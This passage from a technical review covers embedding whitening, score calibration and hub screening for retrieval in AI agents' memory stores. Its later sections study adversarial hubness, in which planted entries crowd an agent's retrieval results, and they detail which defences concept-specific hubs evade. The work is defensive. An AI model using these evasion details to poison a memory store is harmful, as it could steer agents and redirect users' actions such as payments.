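BERT wasn't trained to compare texts. According to *REZE* (2026), two papers from 2021 found that whitening could make its sentence embeddings much more isotropic without further training.

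Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to search in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*. They fine-tuned BERT as two retrievers. RepBERT produces one vector per text, as an agent's memory normally does, and ColBERT produces one per token (a word or part of a word). The table shows NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

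| Collection | RepBERT | RepBERT, whitened | ColBERT | ColBERT, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.590 | 0.630 |
| Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.347 | 0.402 | 0.423 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.219 | 0.288 | 0.301 |

Whitening also helped on text unlike the training data. It raised the score of a RepBERT model trained on MS MARCO and tested on Robust04 from 0.216 to 0.300.

These encoders had been trained for retrieval, so whitening can help encoders with that training too. But their training sets were small (4,500 to 372,000 examples), and RepBERT scored low before whitening. The test also only reordered lists of candidate documents, so it doesn't show whether whitening brings the right document into the top k of a whole collection.

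### Thirteen configurations on clinical documents

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, compared 11 models in 13 configurations, including BERT models trained on biomedical text, general and biomedical retrieval encoders, and large language models used as encoders. Mikkelsen tested them on three collections of 100 documents each: medical transcriptions, published case reports and synthetic clinical notes. For each collection, GPT-4o wrote 100 keyword queries and 100 natural-language queries from the documents' metadata, and each query had one correct document.

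Mikkelsen fitted ZCA whitening, defined in the previous section, to documents alone. Each of the five rounds used 80 documents for fitting and queries about the other 20 for testing, with all 100 documents ranked for each query. The main measure was MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the right document's rank, or zero if that document is not in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores.

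| Configuration | Mean cosine between documents | MRR@10 | MRR@10, whitened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-base | 0.65–0.92 | 0.879 | 0.830 | −0.050 |
| BGE-base | 0.65–0.92 | 0.872 | 0.826 | −0.046 |
| Nomic, without prefixes | 0.638 | 0.867 | 0.818 | −0.049 |
| Nomic | 0.65–0.92 | 0.862 | 0.811 | −0.051 |
| MedCPT | 0.65–0.92 | 0.816 | 0.770 | −0.045 |
| BioLORD | 0.300 | 0.798 | 0.777 | −0.021 |
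| E5-Mistral, averaged tokens, no instruction | 0.751 | 0.663 | 0.729 | +0.066 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.974 | 0.523 | 0.683 | +0.160 |
| BioMistral | 0.65–0.92 | 0.424 | 0.585 | +0.161 |
| BioBERT | 0.958 | 0.396 | 0.592 | +0.196 |
| E5-Mistral | 0.546 | 0.318 | 0.622 | +0.304 |
| BERT-base | 0.926 | 0.250 | 0.449 | +0.200 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.930 | 0.229 | 0.436 | +0.207 |

Whitening hurt the six configurations that were already good at this task and helped the seven that weren't. The overall pattern is clear, though BioLORD's small loss could be due to chance, since the standard errors are between 0.015 and 0.033.

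Mikkelsen describes the split as one between encoders with and without retrieval training. E5-Mistral doesn't fit, because it was trained for retrieval and gained the most. Mikkelsen says its geometry was still "uncalibrated", but this explanation is circular because Mikkelsen assigns models to the two groups by how they respond to whitening. Mean cosine doesn't explain E5-Mistral's gain either, since its mean cosine is the second lowest in the table. A low starting score predicts gains better. E5-Mistral's low score may partly reflect how Mikkelsen ran it, because averaging its token vectors and dropping the instruction doubled the score.

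Whitening didn't make any weak encoder good. The best of the seven weak encoders reached 0.729, still below the worst of the other six after whitening. BGE-base has the same architecture as BERT-base, so a developer using BERT-base could get 0.872 by switching to BGE-base, compared with 0.449 by whitening. Keyword search scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on these collections.

Mikkelsen also recorded recall@10, the share of queries whose right document reaches the top ten, but the main whitening results are in MRR@10. Recall@10 matters more for an agent that reads ten entries. If the right note slips from first place to second, that query's contribution to MRR@10 halves, but recall@10 doesn't change. Recall@10 can't be lower than MRR@10, so whitened BGE-base must still have ranked the right document in the top ten for at least 83% of queries. However, this is easy to do with only 100 documents.

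### Current encoders on larger benchmarks

Ren and colleagues avoided the problem of small samples by fitting their corrections on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then ran five encoders on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark of embedding tasks. The table shows the change in average score in percentage points.

| Encoder | Length of mean embedding | Mean direction deleted | All-but-the-top, one axis | Whitening |
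|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Arctic, medium | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening lowered every encoder's average score, and the most anisotropic encoder lost the most. The averages cover classification and other tasks as well as search, so the effect on retrieval alone could differ.

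Ren and colleagues measured retrieval on 38 encoders with each of the two ways of removing the mean. Deleting the mean direction clearly improved retrieval on 22 encoders and clearly worsened it on four. Subtracting the mean improved it on 19 and worsened it on seven. Other encoders may gain less, because the five Arctic encoders account for about 80% of the total retrieval gain by one of the paper's measures, and the researchers deliberately added encoders with long mean embeddings. Still, the correction with the best theoretical case against universal hubs seems to reduce recall very little. The training penalty that Li and colleagues tried also did not reduce search quality on their financial questions.

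Results on code search are more favourable to whitening. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) searched for code using written comments as queries. Whitening with an adjustable strength raised the MRR of Code Llama, a language model without contrastive training, by 0.23 to 0.48 across seven programming languages. CodeT5+, which had contrastive training, gained at most 0.007 on the six main languages. Both results are optimistic because the researchers fitted the whitening on the test sets and reported the best strength for each case.

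Mikkelsen cites this work as showing the same split between weak and strong encoders, but the evidence is mixed. Diera and colleagues write that standard whitening hurt a fine-tuned CodeBERT on most datasets, but their tables show that it helped on five of six languages.

### Does anisotropy harm search at all?

Uniformly high cosine scores don't by themselves change a ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that rankings become nearly random if all embeddings have a cosine above 0.7, and recommends whitening as a simple fix, but the warning is wrong as stated. In Mikkelsen's tests, GTE-base had a mean cosine of at least 0.65 and the best MRR@10. BioLORD, whose training explicitly promotes isotropy, had the lowest mean cosine and the worst MRR@10 of the six strong configurations.

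The spread of variance seems to be more closely related to search quality. Across the 13 configurations, the effective number of dimensions ($P$ in the formula for IsoScore) had a rank correlation of 0.74 with MRR@10. In nine of the 11 configurations that Mikkelsen examined, it also tracked MRR@10 across a model's layers more closely than mean cosine did. But whitening maximizes $P$, and the strong encoders got worse after it. Good training probably improves both $P$ and search quality, in which case raising $P$ afterwards needn't help.

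The best amount of isotropy also depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) summarises earlier findings that isotropy generally helps with sentence similarity and retrieval. It also cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that more isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering, and *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024), which argues that isotropy conflicts with the compact groups that clustering and classification need. Compact groups have some use in an agent's memory too, since a question about a trip to Lisbon should retrieve several notes about that trip.

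Whitening hardly matters for some purposes. *Characterizing Human Semantic Navigation in Concept Production as Trajectories in Embedding Space* (2026) uses embeddings to track how people move from one concept to the next when listing words. Whitening OpenAI embeddings barely changed its measures on two datasets.

Correction does help with anomaly detection. In *Enhancing Two Steps Textual Anomaly Detection through Anisotropy Mitigation*, Fihey, Labeau and Mozharovskyi (2026) found that a simple adjustment to the embeddings significantly improved the detection of texts unlike those in a reference set. Standard detection algorithms often rely on distances, so they are sensitive to how the embeddings are distributed. A developer could therefore keep two copies of each vector, a corrected one for detecting unusual entries and the original for recall.

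### Why whitening can lower recall

Whitening gives every principal axis the same weight, whether it carries meaning or noise. A simple calculation shows when this helps. Suppose the embeddings are already centred, and let $\rho_i$ be the share of the variance $\lambda_i$ along axis $i$ that a query has in common with the note it should retrieve. The rest is noise. The right note's average score, measured in standard deviations of the scores of unrelated notes, is

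$$M_{\text{original}}=\sqrt P\,\frac{\sum_i\rho_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad M_{\text{whitened}}=\sqrt n\;\frac1n\sum_i\rho_i.$$

Whitening replaces $P$ with the full number of dimensions $n$, so high scores occur by chance less often. But it also replaces the variance-weighted average of $\rho_i$ with a plain average, so low-variance axes count as much as high-variance ones.

In an illustrative case with 1,000 axes, the strongest 100 hold 90% of the variance and have $\rho=0.8$. If the other 900 are pure noise, whitening cuts the right note's lead from 8.0 standard deviations to 2.5, barely enough to put it in the top ten in a store of 1,000 notes. If the weak axes have $\rho=0.3$, whitening raises the lead from 8.3 to 11.1. Whitening breaks even when the weak axes have $\rho$ of about 0.2.

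This would explain both sets of results. Contrastive training rewards an encoder for features that match queries to their passages, so its strong axes probably carry most of the useful meaning, and whitening removes the extra weight on those axes. In weaker encoders, the strong axes may carry less of the useful meaning. For example, Jung and colleagues found a few coordinates with extreme values in RepBERT's embeddings, which whitening evened out.

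### Estimating a covariance from 500 memories

A personal memory store is usually too small to estimate a covariance reliably. If a store holds 500 memories with 1,024 coordinates each, the centred vectors span at most 499 dimensions. The sample variance is therefore zero in at least 525 directions, even if future notes and queries will vary in them, so whitening would have to divide by zero.

The other 499 estimates are poor as well. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates would still range from about 0.19 to 5.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. Whitening would then correct for differences that don't exist, stretching some axes by a factor of 2.3 and shrinking others to 0.41 of their length.

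Adding a small constant to every variance avoids the division by zero but can greatly magnify components in directions absent from the notes used for the fit. Mikkelsen's default constant of 0.00001 multiplies these components by 316. Queries and later notes do have such components, so a new note on roughly the right subject, including a planted one, could outrank an older note that answers the question.

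The same effect may have made whitening look better than it is in Mikkelsen's tests. A query should score close to zero against the 80 documents used for the fit, so the right document mainly has to outrank the other 19. Fitting on all 100 documents avoids this, and Mikkelsen reports that whitening fitted this way also generally helped the weak encoders and hurt the strong ones. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than their size. Changing the constant moved some models' results by as much as 0.75, but the six strong configurations got worse at every value tested.

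Whitening also worked less well on the synthetic notes, which Mikkelsen attributes to their uniform wording. Their embeddings varied in few directions, so whitening amplified more noise. A memory full of short notes beginning "User prefers" or "User asked" could have the same weakness.

One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a perfectly even one:

$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha vI,$$

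where $v$ is the average variance per direction and $I$ is the identity matrix. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives full whitening and $\alpha=1$ gives plain centring. In the example with 500 memories, $\alpha=0.5$ limits the difference between the largest and smallest multipliers to a factor of about 2.6.

Adding a constant $\epsilon$ to every variance is equivalent to shrinkage with $\alpha=\epsilon/(\epsilon+v)$. For vectors of length 1 with 1,024 coordinates and a mean cosine of 0.4, $v$ is about 0.0006, so a constant of 0.00001 amounts to less than 2% shrinkage, which is far too little for a store of this size.

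Dimension reduction is the other common remedy. A developer might keep only the 50 axes with the most variance, which leaves ten memories per axis, and whiten those axes. But a rare subject may lie mostly along the discarded axes. If 499 notes are about work and one records a peanut allergy, the allergy note contributes almost nothing to the total variance, even though it may be the most important one.

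More data would make the covariance estimate more reliable, but whitening might still reduce recall. Mikkelsen expects reliable estimates once there are at least as many documents as dimensions. Ren and colleagues had about 100 or more sentences per dimension, and whitening still lowered every score.

### LongMemEval and LoCoMo

No published study appears to have tested plain whitening on LongMemEval or LoCoMo. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closest with *CoreMem*, a memory system for small devices. It averages the usual cosine score with a second score that centres the embeddings and weights directions by an estimated inverse covariance. To stabilise that estimate, they add ten times the average variance, which they say keeps the weights within about a factor of two of one another. The second score is therefore closer to centring than to whitening.

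On LoCoMo, the share of questions for which the top ten included a right memory rose from 51.5% to 53.2% with MiniLM and fell from 53.6% to 51.0% with gte-Qwen2, a larger encoder. This resembles Mikkelsen's split, though the differences are small. For gte-Qwen2 on LoCoMo, the table shows a slight gain in correct answers, but the text describes a slight loss. On a version of LongMemEval with about 500 memories, MiniLM's share of correct answers rose from 43.6% to 46.2%, a difference of seven questions.

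A correction can drop a relevant memory from the results. In one failure, the question was which hobby Dave had taken up in October 2023, and the answer was photography. Cosine similarity ranked the right memory 34th, within the 50 that the system retrieved. With the combined score, Dave's many remarks about cars filled the results, and the photography memory was no longer among them.

*SuperLocalMemory V3* (2026) also replaces cosine similarity with a variance-weighted score, in a system tuned on LoCoMo. But it derives each "variance" from the size of the coordinates in a single embedding, so it doesn't correct the geometry of the collection.

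Results from general benchmarks may not carry over to memory retrieval. *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark of 193 memory-retrieval tasks, finds that encoders' scores on it correlate only weakly with their scores on ordinary retrieval. A correction that doesn't lower MMTEB scores could still make retrieval from a user's notes worse.

There is also much more recall to gain from other changes to retrieval. In *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder had a recall@10 of 41.6% on LoCoMo and 59.2% on LongMemEval. Using the encoder's token vectors as well as its final embedding raised recall to 67.8% and 95.9%, without retraining. Centring is unlikely to change recall nearly that much in either direction, so a developer can judge it mainly on security. Whitening needs a direct test first, with the covariance estimated from outside text and recall measured at the k the agent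 uses.

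## Does calibrating retrieval scores suppress hubs?

In the only published test against planted hubs, which used text to search for images, score calibration removed universal hubs from the top rank but left most concept-specific hubs there. No published study appears to have tested calibration against hubs planted in a text collection or an agent's memory.

Calibration changes the retrieval scores without changing the embeddings. It subtracts a larger penalty from an entry's score the more highly that entry scores against queries in general. The developer estimates how highly each entry scores in general from a query bank, a sample of representative queries.

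### How to set the penalty

The simplest penalty is an entry's average score over the whole bank. For vectors of length 1 and a bank $B$ of $N$ queries with mean $m_B$,

$$q\cdot d-\frac1N\sum_{b\in B}b\cdot d=(q-m_B)\cdot d.$$

The right-hand side is the score after subtracting the mean query from $q$, so centring the queries is already a form of calibration. Centring weights every bank query equally. More elaborate methods give extra weight to the queries an entry matches best, so they can also penalise an entry that is popular on only one subject.

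CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling) comes from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), which used it to match words between languages. Its score is

$$\text{CSLS}(q,d)=2\cos(q,d)-r(q)-r(d),$$

where $r(d)$ is the entry's average cosine with its $K$ nearest queries in the bank, and $r(q)$ is the query's average cosine with its $K$ nearest entries. $K$ is usually 10, and in *MINER* anything from 5 to 20 worked about equally well. As *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out, $r(q)$ is the same for every entry, so a ranking can ignore it.

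Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medication. The table shows invented scores for four entries.

| Entry | Cosine with the query | $r(d)$ | CSLS without $r(q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Right memory | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Concept-specific hub on medication | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Unrelated note | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Both hubs rank above the right memory by cosine alone. CSLS puts the right memory ahead of the universal hub, but the concept-specific hub still ranks first. Few queries in this bank are about that hub's subject, so most of its ten nearest bank queries are about something else and don't match it especially well. With ten or more medication queries in the bank, its $r(d)$ would rise to about 0.80 and its CSLS score would fall to 0.80. The right memory's $r(d)$ would rise too, but probably by less, since it answers only some of those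 queries.

The universal hub also still scores well above the unrelated note. If the memory holds few notes about medication, an agent that reads ten entries will still read the hub. Every note matches some bank queries fairly well, so $r(d)$ penalises ordinary notes as well as hubs. Doubling the penalty wouldn't change the order of these four entries. Using an average over the whole bank might change it, because the hub's average would stay near 0.79 while the unrelated note's could be as low as 0.45.

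Mutual proximity, an older method, replaces the score with a probability. In its simplest form, if $s=\cos(q,d)$,

$$\text{MP}(q,d)=\Pr_{e}\big[\cos(q,e)<s\big]\cdot\Pr_{b}\big[\cos(b,d)<s\big].$$

The first factor is the share of entries $e$ that score lower than $d$ against this query, and the second is the share of bank queries $b$ that score lower than $q$ against this entry. A universal hub scores about the same against every query, so its second factor is around 0.5. The right memory matches this query better than nearly all others, so both of its factors are close to 1. Both factors are also close to 1 for a concept-specific hub if its subject makes up only 1% or 2% of the bank.

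### Querybank normalisation

Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, brought several of these methods into one framework, QB-Norm, for searching images, video and sound with text. Their recommended version starts from a formula called the inverted softmax:

$$\eta(q,d)=\frac{e^{\beta\cos(q,d)}}{\sum_{b\in B}e^{\beta\cos(b,d)}}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a score with the same ranking and a visible penalty:

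$$\cos(q,d)-h(d),\qquad h(d)=\frac1\beta\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{b\in B}e^{\beta\cos(b,d)}\right).$$

*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) derives essentially the same result. The constant $\beta$ controls how much the best-matching queries count. $h(d)$ approaches the plain average of the entry's scores as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the highest of those scores as $\beta$ grows. Bogolin and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 20.

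They also add a safeguard. Before any search, the system lists the entries that rank first for at least one bank query. For a new query, it applies the penalty only if the entry with the highest ordinary score is on that list, and otherwise uses the ordinary scores.

Newer methods mainly change how much computation the penalty takes or which data it uses. *Balance Act* (2023) adds a second bank, made of typical entries. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ranks entries by $\cos(q,d)-\alpha\,r(d)$, which gives the same order as CSLS when $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Using a vector index to find only the nearest bank queries, instead of comparing every entry with every bank query, made the method over 100 times faster and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

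The system can store each entry's penalty in advance. Chowdhury and colleagues append it to the entry's vector as an extra coordinate and append −1 to the query's vector, so their dot product subtracts the penalty. A memory store that uses cosine would have to switch to the dot product, because cosine would rescale the extended vectors and change the result.

### The test on planted hubs

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* tested QB-Norm on the planted images described earlier, with ImageBind as the encoder. The attacker hadn't adapted the images to the defence. The researchers recomputed every penalty after planting each image, which is the best case for the defender. The table shows the percentage of captions for which each image ranked first or in the top ten. For concept-specific hubs, the percentages cover only the targeted captions.

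| Image | First, no defence | First, QB-Norm | Top ten, no defence | Top ten, QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub | 85.1 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 12.2 |
| Hub for a cluster of similar captions | 100 | 95.3 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Hub for captions containing a chosen word | 28.6 | 22.9 | 61.7 | 53.6 |
| Correct image, with a universal hub present | 10.9 | 49.7 | 79.8 | 82.6 |

QB-Norm didn't harm ordinary search. With no planted image in the collection, the correct image ranked first for 49.9% of captions with QB-Norm, up from 48.4% without it.

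The universal hub's remaining 12.2% is probably a side effect of the safeguard. Without the defence, a genuine image outranked the hub for about 15% of captions. If that image wasn't on the list of suspected hubs, the scores weren't adjusted and the hub stayed just below the image. This would explain why the hub never ranked first but often made the top ten. Applying the penalty to every query should remove most of these cases, but it would also remove the safeguard.

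According to the paper, concept-specific hubs survive because their target queries differ from the typical queries in the bank. The formula for $h(d)$ shows how large this effect can be. If a planted entry scores 0.3 higher against queries on its subject than against all others, the table gives the extra penalty for that lead when $\beta=20$.

| Subject's share of the bank | Extra penalty | Lead that remains |
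|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 100% (a universal hub) | 0.30 | 0 |

Each cluster in the test contained about 25 of the 25,000 captions, or 0.1%. If the query bank had a similar mix, QB-Norm would have barely penalized hubs aimed at those clusters for their popularity. It did reduce how often these hubs appeared in the top ten for unrelated captions, from 18.4% to 7.6%, which made the surviving hubs less conspicuous.

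The researchers also tried a faster variant that, like Chowdhury and colleagues' method, uses only each image's nearest bank queries. With this variant, the universal hub ranked first for 3.3% of captions but in the top ten for 45.2%. This can happen because, as in the medication example, a penalty based on nearest queries can put the right entry ahead of a hub without putting the hub behind unrelated entries. For an agent that reads ten entries, the variant would stop fewer than 55% of the hub's appearances. The researchers expect an adaptive attacker to do better still, but leave that test to future work.

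The faster variant might do better than QB-Norm against concept-specific hubs. It applies its full penalty once the bank holds about ten queries on a subject, however large the rest of the bank is, while QB-Norm's softmax penalty depends on the subject's share of the bank. The researchers tested the variant only on universal hubs.

### Evidence from text

Calibration has long been used to match texts. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) uses a score proportional to CSLS to find sentences that are translations of each other. In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026), word translation was more accurate with CSLS than with plain cosine, so calibration can help with recent encoders too. Memory retrieval differs from translation because one memory can be relevant to many requests, while a word or sentence usually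 has only a few correct translations.

Nielsen and Hansen tested mutual proximity on Sentence-BERT encoders in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. In one test on 20 Newsgroups forum posts, it reduced from 0.35 to 0.20 the share of nearest-neighbour places that would need reassigning to spread them evenly. But the skewness of the k-occurrences rose from 8.79 to 20.98 because the largest hubs remained. Applying f-norm, which gives each coordinate the same distribution, before mutual proximity lowered the skewness to 0.42.

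The surviving hubs were blank posts, so they may be weaker evidence about universal hubs than was assumed in the earlier discussion of f-norm. Of the 268 blank posts, ten were very popular neighbours, but 252 were never among another text's ten nearest neighbours. Blank posts probably have nearly identical embeddings. If so, they are one another's nearest neighbours, and the search may break ties in favour of the same ten each time. Calibration can't separate entries with identical scores, whereas f-norm assigns tied values different ranks. A planted entry would not normally have hundreds of exact copies.

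Combining the two methods also made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate on the forum posts. With all-MiniLM-L12-v2, its error rate fell from 32.4% to 30.0%. The error rate barely changed on the news stories and the questions and answers, where hubness was already low.

An agent's ordinary recall would probably improve only slightly. In Bogolin and colleagues' tests, QB-Norm raised the share of text queries whose top result was the right video from 29.6% to 33.3%. When both queries and entries were images, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points on two collections. A memory store also matches queries to entries of the same type. Chowdhury and colleagues also found smaller gains with encoders already trained for the collection, 1.5 points instead of 7.1 for one encoder.

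### Where would a personal query bank come from?

Some recent image-search papers, including *MINER* and *Unified Multi-Dataset Training for TBPS* (2026), use the test queries themselves as the bank. An agent can't know its future queries, but past ones may work nearly as well. With a bank of 60,000 past captions, Bogolin and colleagues' video search ranked the right video first for 17.3% of queries, compared with 17.5% with a bank of test queries and 14.9% without calibration. A few thousand past captions were enough for most of the gain.

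The bank has to resemble real queries. The next table shows how often the right video reached the top ten with different banks of 5,000 captions. Without calibration, the figure was 51.5%.

| Source of the bank | CSLS (%) | Inverted softmax (%) | Inverted softmax with the safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 54.4 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Similar collection | 54.1 | 53.9 | 54.0 |
| Descriptions of film scenes | 48.5 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
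| Same collection, captions chosen to retrieve few videos | 50.4 | 45.0 | 51.5 |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the collection, so they revealed little about which videos were hubs. Public search queries could fail in the same way on a personal memory. Most of them would have no good match among one user's notes, and calibration would penalize the few notes they did retrieve.

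The user's own past queries are a better match, but a newly installed agent has none, and keeping them means storing a log of private requests. They also cover rare subjects poorly. Someone may ask about work every day but about money transfers only twice a year, so the query bank would contain little on the subject an attacker would target to redirect a payment. The developer could add about a dozen standard queries on each sensitive subject. By the calculations above, this would help CSLS much more than QB-Norm, though nobody has tested it.

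If many people share the memory, a bank built from users' queries also gives outsiders a new way to interfere. Ten queries that closely match a genuine note could raise its $r(d)$ from 0.60 to, say, 0.95. In the medication example, the right memory's CSLS score would fall from 0.92 to 0.57, below the universal hub's 0.81. The softmax penalty is harder to manipulate this way. In a bank of 5,000, ten such queries would lower the note's cosine score by about 0.06, compared with 0.18 for CSLS. Limiting how many bank queries come from any one user would help protect both methods.

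### Updating the penalties

Recomputing everything after each addition takes a lot of computation for a large image service, which may need a bank of millions of queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* therefore considers updating the penalties periodically instead. A newly planted hub then has no penalty until the next update, so it can appear in results as if there were no defence.

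A personal memory can close this gap with little computation. An entry's penalty depends only on the entry and the bank, so the system can compute it before making the entry searchable. With a bank of 5,000 queries and 1,536 coordinates per vector, that takes fewer than 8 million multiplications. Updating QB-Norm's list of suspected hubs takes a little more work, because a new entry can displace old ones from first place. *When Global Gating Is Enough* reports times for similar operations: 0.18 milliseconds to score a new document against 5,571 queries and 0.72 milliseconds to update the record of what each query retrieves, compared with 26.4 milliseconds to compute the document's embedding.

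The bank takes about 31 megabytes per user at four bytes per number, which matters more to a service with millions of users than to a single assistant. The system also has to update the stored penalties when the bank changes, but this is quick for 1,000 notes.

### Would calibration demote useful memories?

Calibration penalizes items that score highly for many queries. *A Strong and Robust Baseline for Text-Image Matching* (2019) justifies CSLS and the inverted softmax by assuming that each item should be the best match for only one query. This assumption can fail even in translation. *CCMatrix* (2019) notes that a collection of billions of sentences may contain several perfect translations of the same sentence. It warns against setting $K$, the number of nearest neighbours averaged, so low that all of them are valid translations, because a correct match then hardly stands out from the average.

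In an agent's memory, a note such as "User is vegetarian" is useful for questions about restaurants, recipes and airline meals. Suppose it has a cosine of 0.78 with a question about where to eat, and an $r(d)$ of 0.70 because the user often asks about food. Its CSLS score is 0.86. A note about a restaurant the user once liked, with a cosine of 0.74 and an $r(d)$ of 0.58, scores 0.90 and ranks above it. Losing one place does no harm when the agent reads ten entries, but it could do harm when the agent reads only three or the user has many notes about restaurants.

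Calibration doesn't always penalize broad content heavily, though. *When Global Gating Is Enough* compared 1,500 definitions and overviews with random documents and found them no more likely to score highly across many queries. A measure of how well the scores separated the two groups was 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. For the 1,000 documents that real queries retrieved most often, it was 0.992. Calibration would therefore mainly penalize entries that already appear in many results, even when they appear because they are useful.

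Vector search will often miss some standing preferences, with or without calibration. "User prefers short answers", for example, applies to every request but resembles hardly any of them. A short profile that the agent always reads is a better place for such notes, provided outsiders can't write to it, because the agent would read a planted entry on every request.

A developer could also adjust scores by usefulness as well as similarity. *The Retriever Should Remember* (2026) describes a memory that learns from earlier rankings which entries have been useful for which requests. Such a memory could keep a popular note near the top because it had helped before, but a planted entry that looked relevant might gain the same advantage. *HingeMem* (Zhong, Gao and Wang, 2026) favours memories that involve frequently mentioned people, places and topics, and adds a term to keep them from overshadowing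 rarer ones. Boosting frequent topics works against calibration, so a developer who used both would need to test how they interact.

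## Can hub-like entries be screened out at writing or retrieval?

In the published tests, screening finds nearly all universal hubs. But it also tends to flag the ordinary entries that searches return most often, and it can miss a group of entries planted for a single query. Screening's mistakes do more harm than those of score calibration, because screening refuses or removes entries, while calibration keeps every entry and lowers some scores.

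### Counting reverse neighbours

Most screens estimate how many queries would retrieve an entry. Suppose a developer has $M$ sample queries $q_1,\dots,q_M$, and let $\tau_j$ be the score of the $k$th best entry for query $q_j$. A new entry $d$ would enter the top k for that query if it scored above $\tau_j$, so the share of sample queries that would retrieve it is

$$h(d)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\,[\,q_j\cdot d>\tau_j\,].$$

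The queries counted here are the entry's reverse neighbours. The screen flags the entry if $h(d)$ exceeds a limit, which the developer can set to flag, say, 1% of harmless entries.

In a store of $N$ entries, the average entry appears in $k/N$ of searches, so even a hub that appears in every search appears only $N/k$ times as often as the average. That is 10,000 times as often for 100,000 entries with k = 10, but 100 times for 1,000 notes with the same k, and four times for 200 notes with k = 50. In the simplified model, small stores that return many entries are the easiest to attack with a universal hub, and they are also where the hub's frequency differs least from the average.

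### Scanning an existing store

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) describes an open-source tool from Cisco that scans a vector database for hubs. The tool runs 10,000 sample queries, half of them random entries from the database and half the centres of clusters of entries. It counts how often each entry appears in the top 20 results, giving extra weight to high ranks and close matches. It measures how far each count lies from the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average.

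A second measure rates, from 0 to 1, how evenly an entry's appearances are spread across groups of queries. Universal hubs scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06. The tool also looks for near-duplicates and checks whether an entry keeps its position when the queries change slightly.

The researchers planted hubs as vectors in three collections of about 5,000 entries each: food photographs (Food-101), everyday photographs (MS-COCO) and financial text (FiQA). These hubs weren't designed to evade the detector.

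| Collection | Planted hubs | Entries flagged | Planted hubs found | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 and MS-COCO (each) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Food-101 and MS-COCO (each) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| FiQA | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Concept-specific hubs were harder to find. In a collection with ten of them and 15 harmless universal hubs, the ten highest scores all belonged to harmless entries. A scan that used only sample queries on the targeted subject found all ten planted hubs. A developer who doesn't know the target would have to scan every subject separately and review more alerts.

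The count also becomes less reliable when planted entries make up much of the store. Habler and colleagues scored how well it ranked planted entries above harmless ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. When at most 2% of entries were planted, the score was 1.00 in all five collections tested. At 10%, it ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. They consider such a large share unlikely, but five planted entries would make up 10% of a new memory with 50 entries.

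To estimate false alarms, they scanned a million MS MARCO passages with nothing planted. Every passage they would have reviewed scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. The comparison is weak because those hubs were in collections 200 times smaller. If the scan again used 10,000 queries with 20 results each, it could have retrieved at most 200,000 passages, so at least 80% would have had a retrieval count of zero.

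In Cisco's announcement of the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala argue that the risk isn't theoretical, citing attacks on Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each attack used a single document, but the announcement gives no evidence that either document was a hub. A document relevant to the user's question could have had the same effect.

### Refusing hubs before storage

A periodic scan leaves a planted entry available until the next scan. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma remove this delay by calculating $h(d)$ before a document becomes searchable. They tested this write-time gate on 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, with BGE-large as the encoder and 5,571 sample queries, none of which the attacker had used. They set the limit on $h(d)$ so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of random documents.

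| Type of document | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Universal hubs (vectors) | 100 |
| Concept-specific hubs (vectors) | 100 |
| Planted hubs made of real text, average of five runs | 91 |
| Natural hubs | 86 |
| Random documents | 1.2 |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1 |
| Wikipedia passages on other subjects | 0 |

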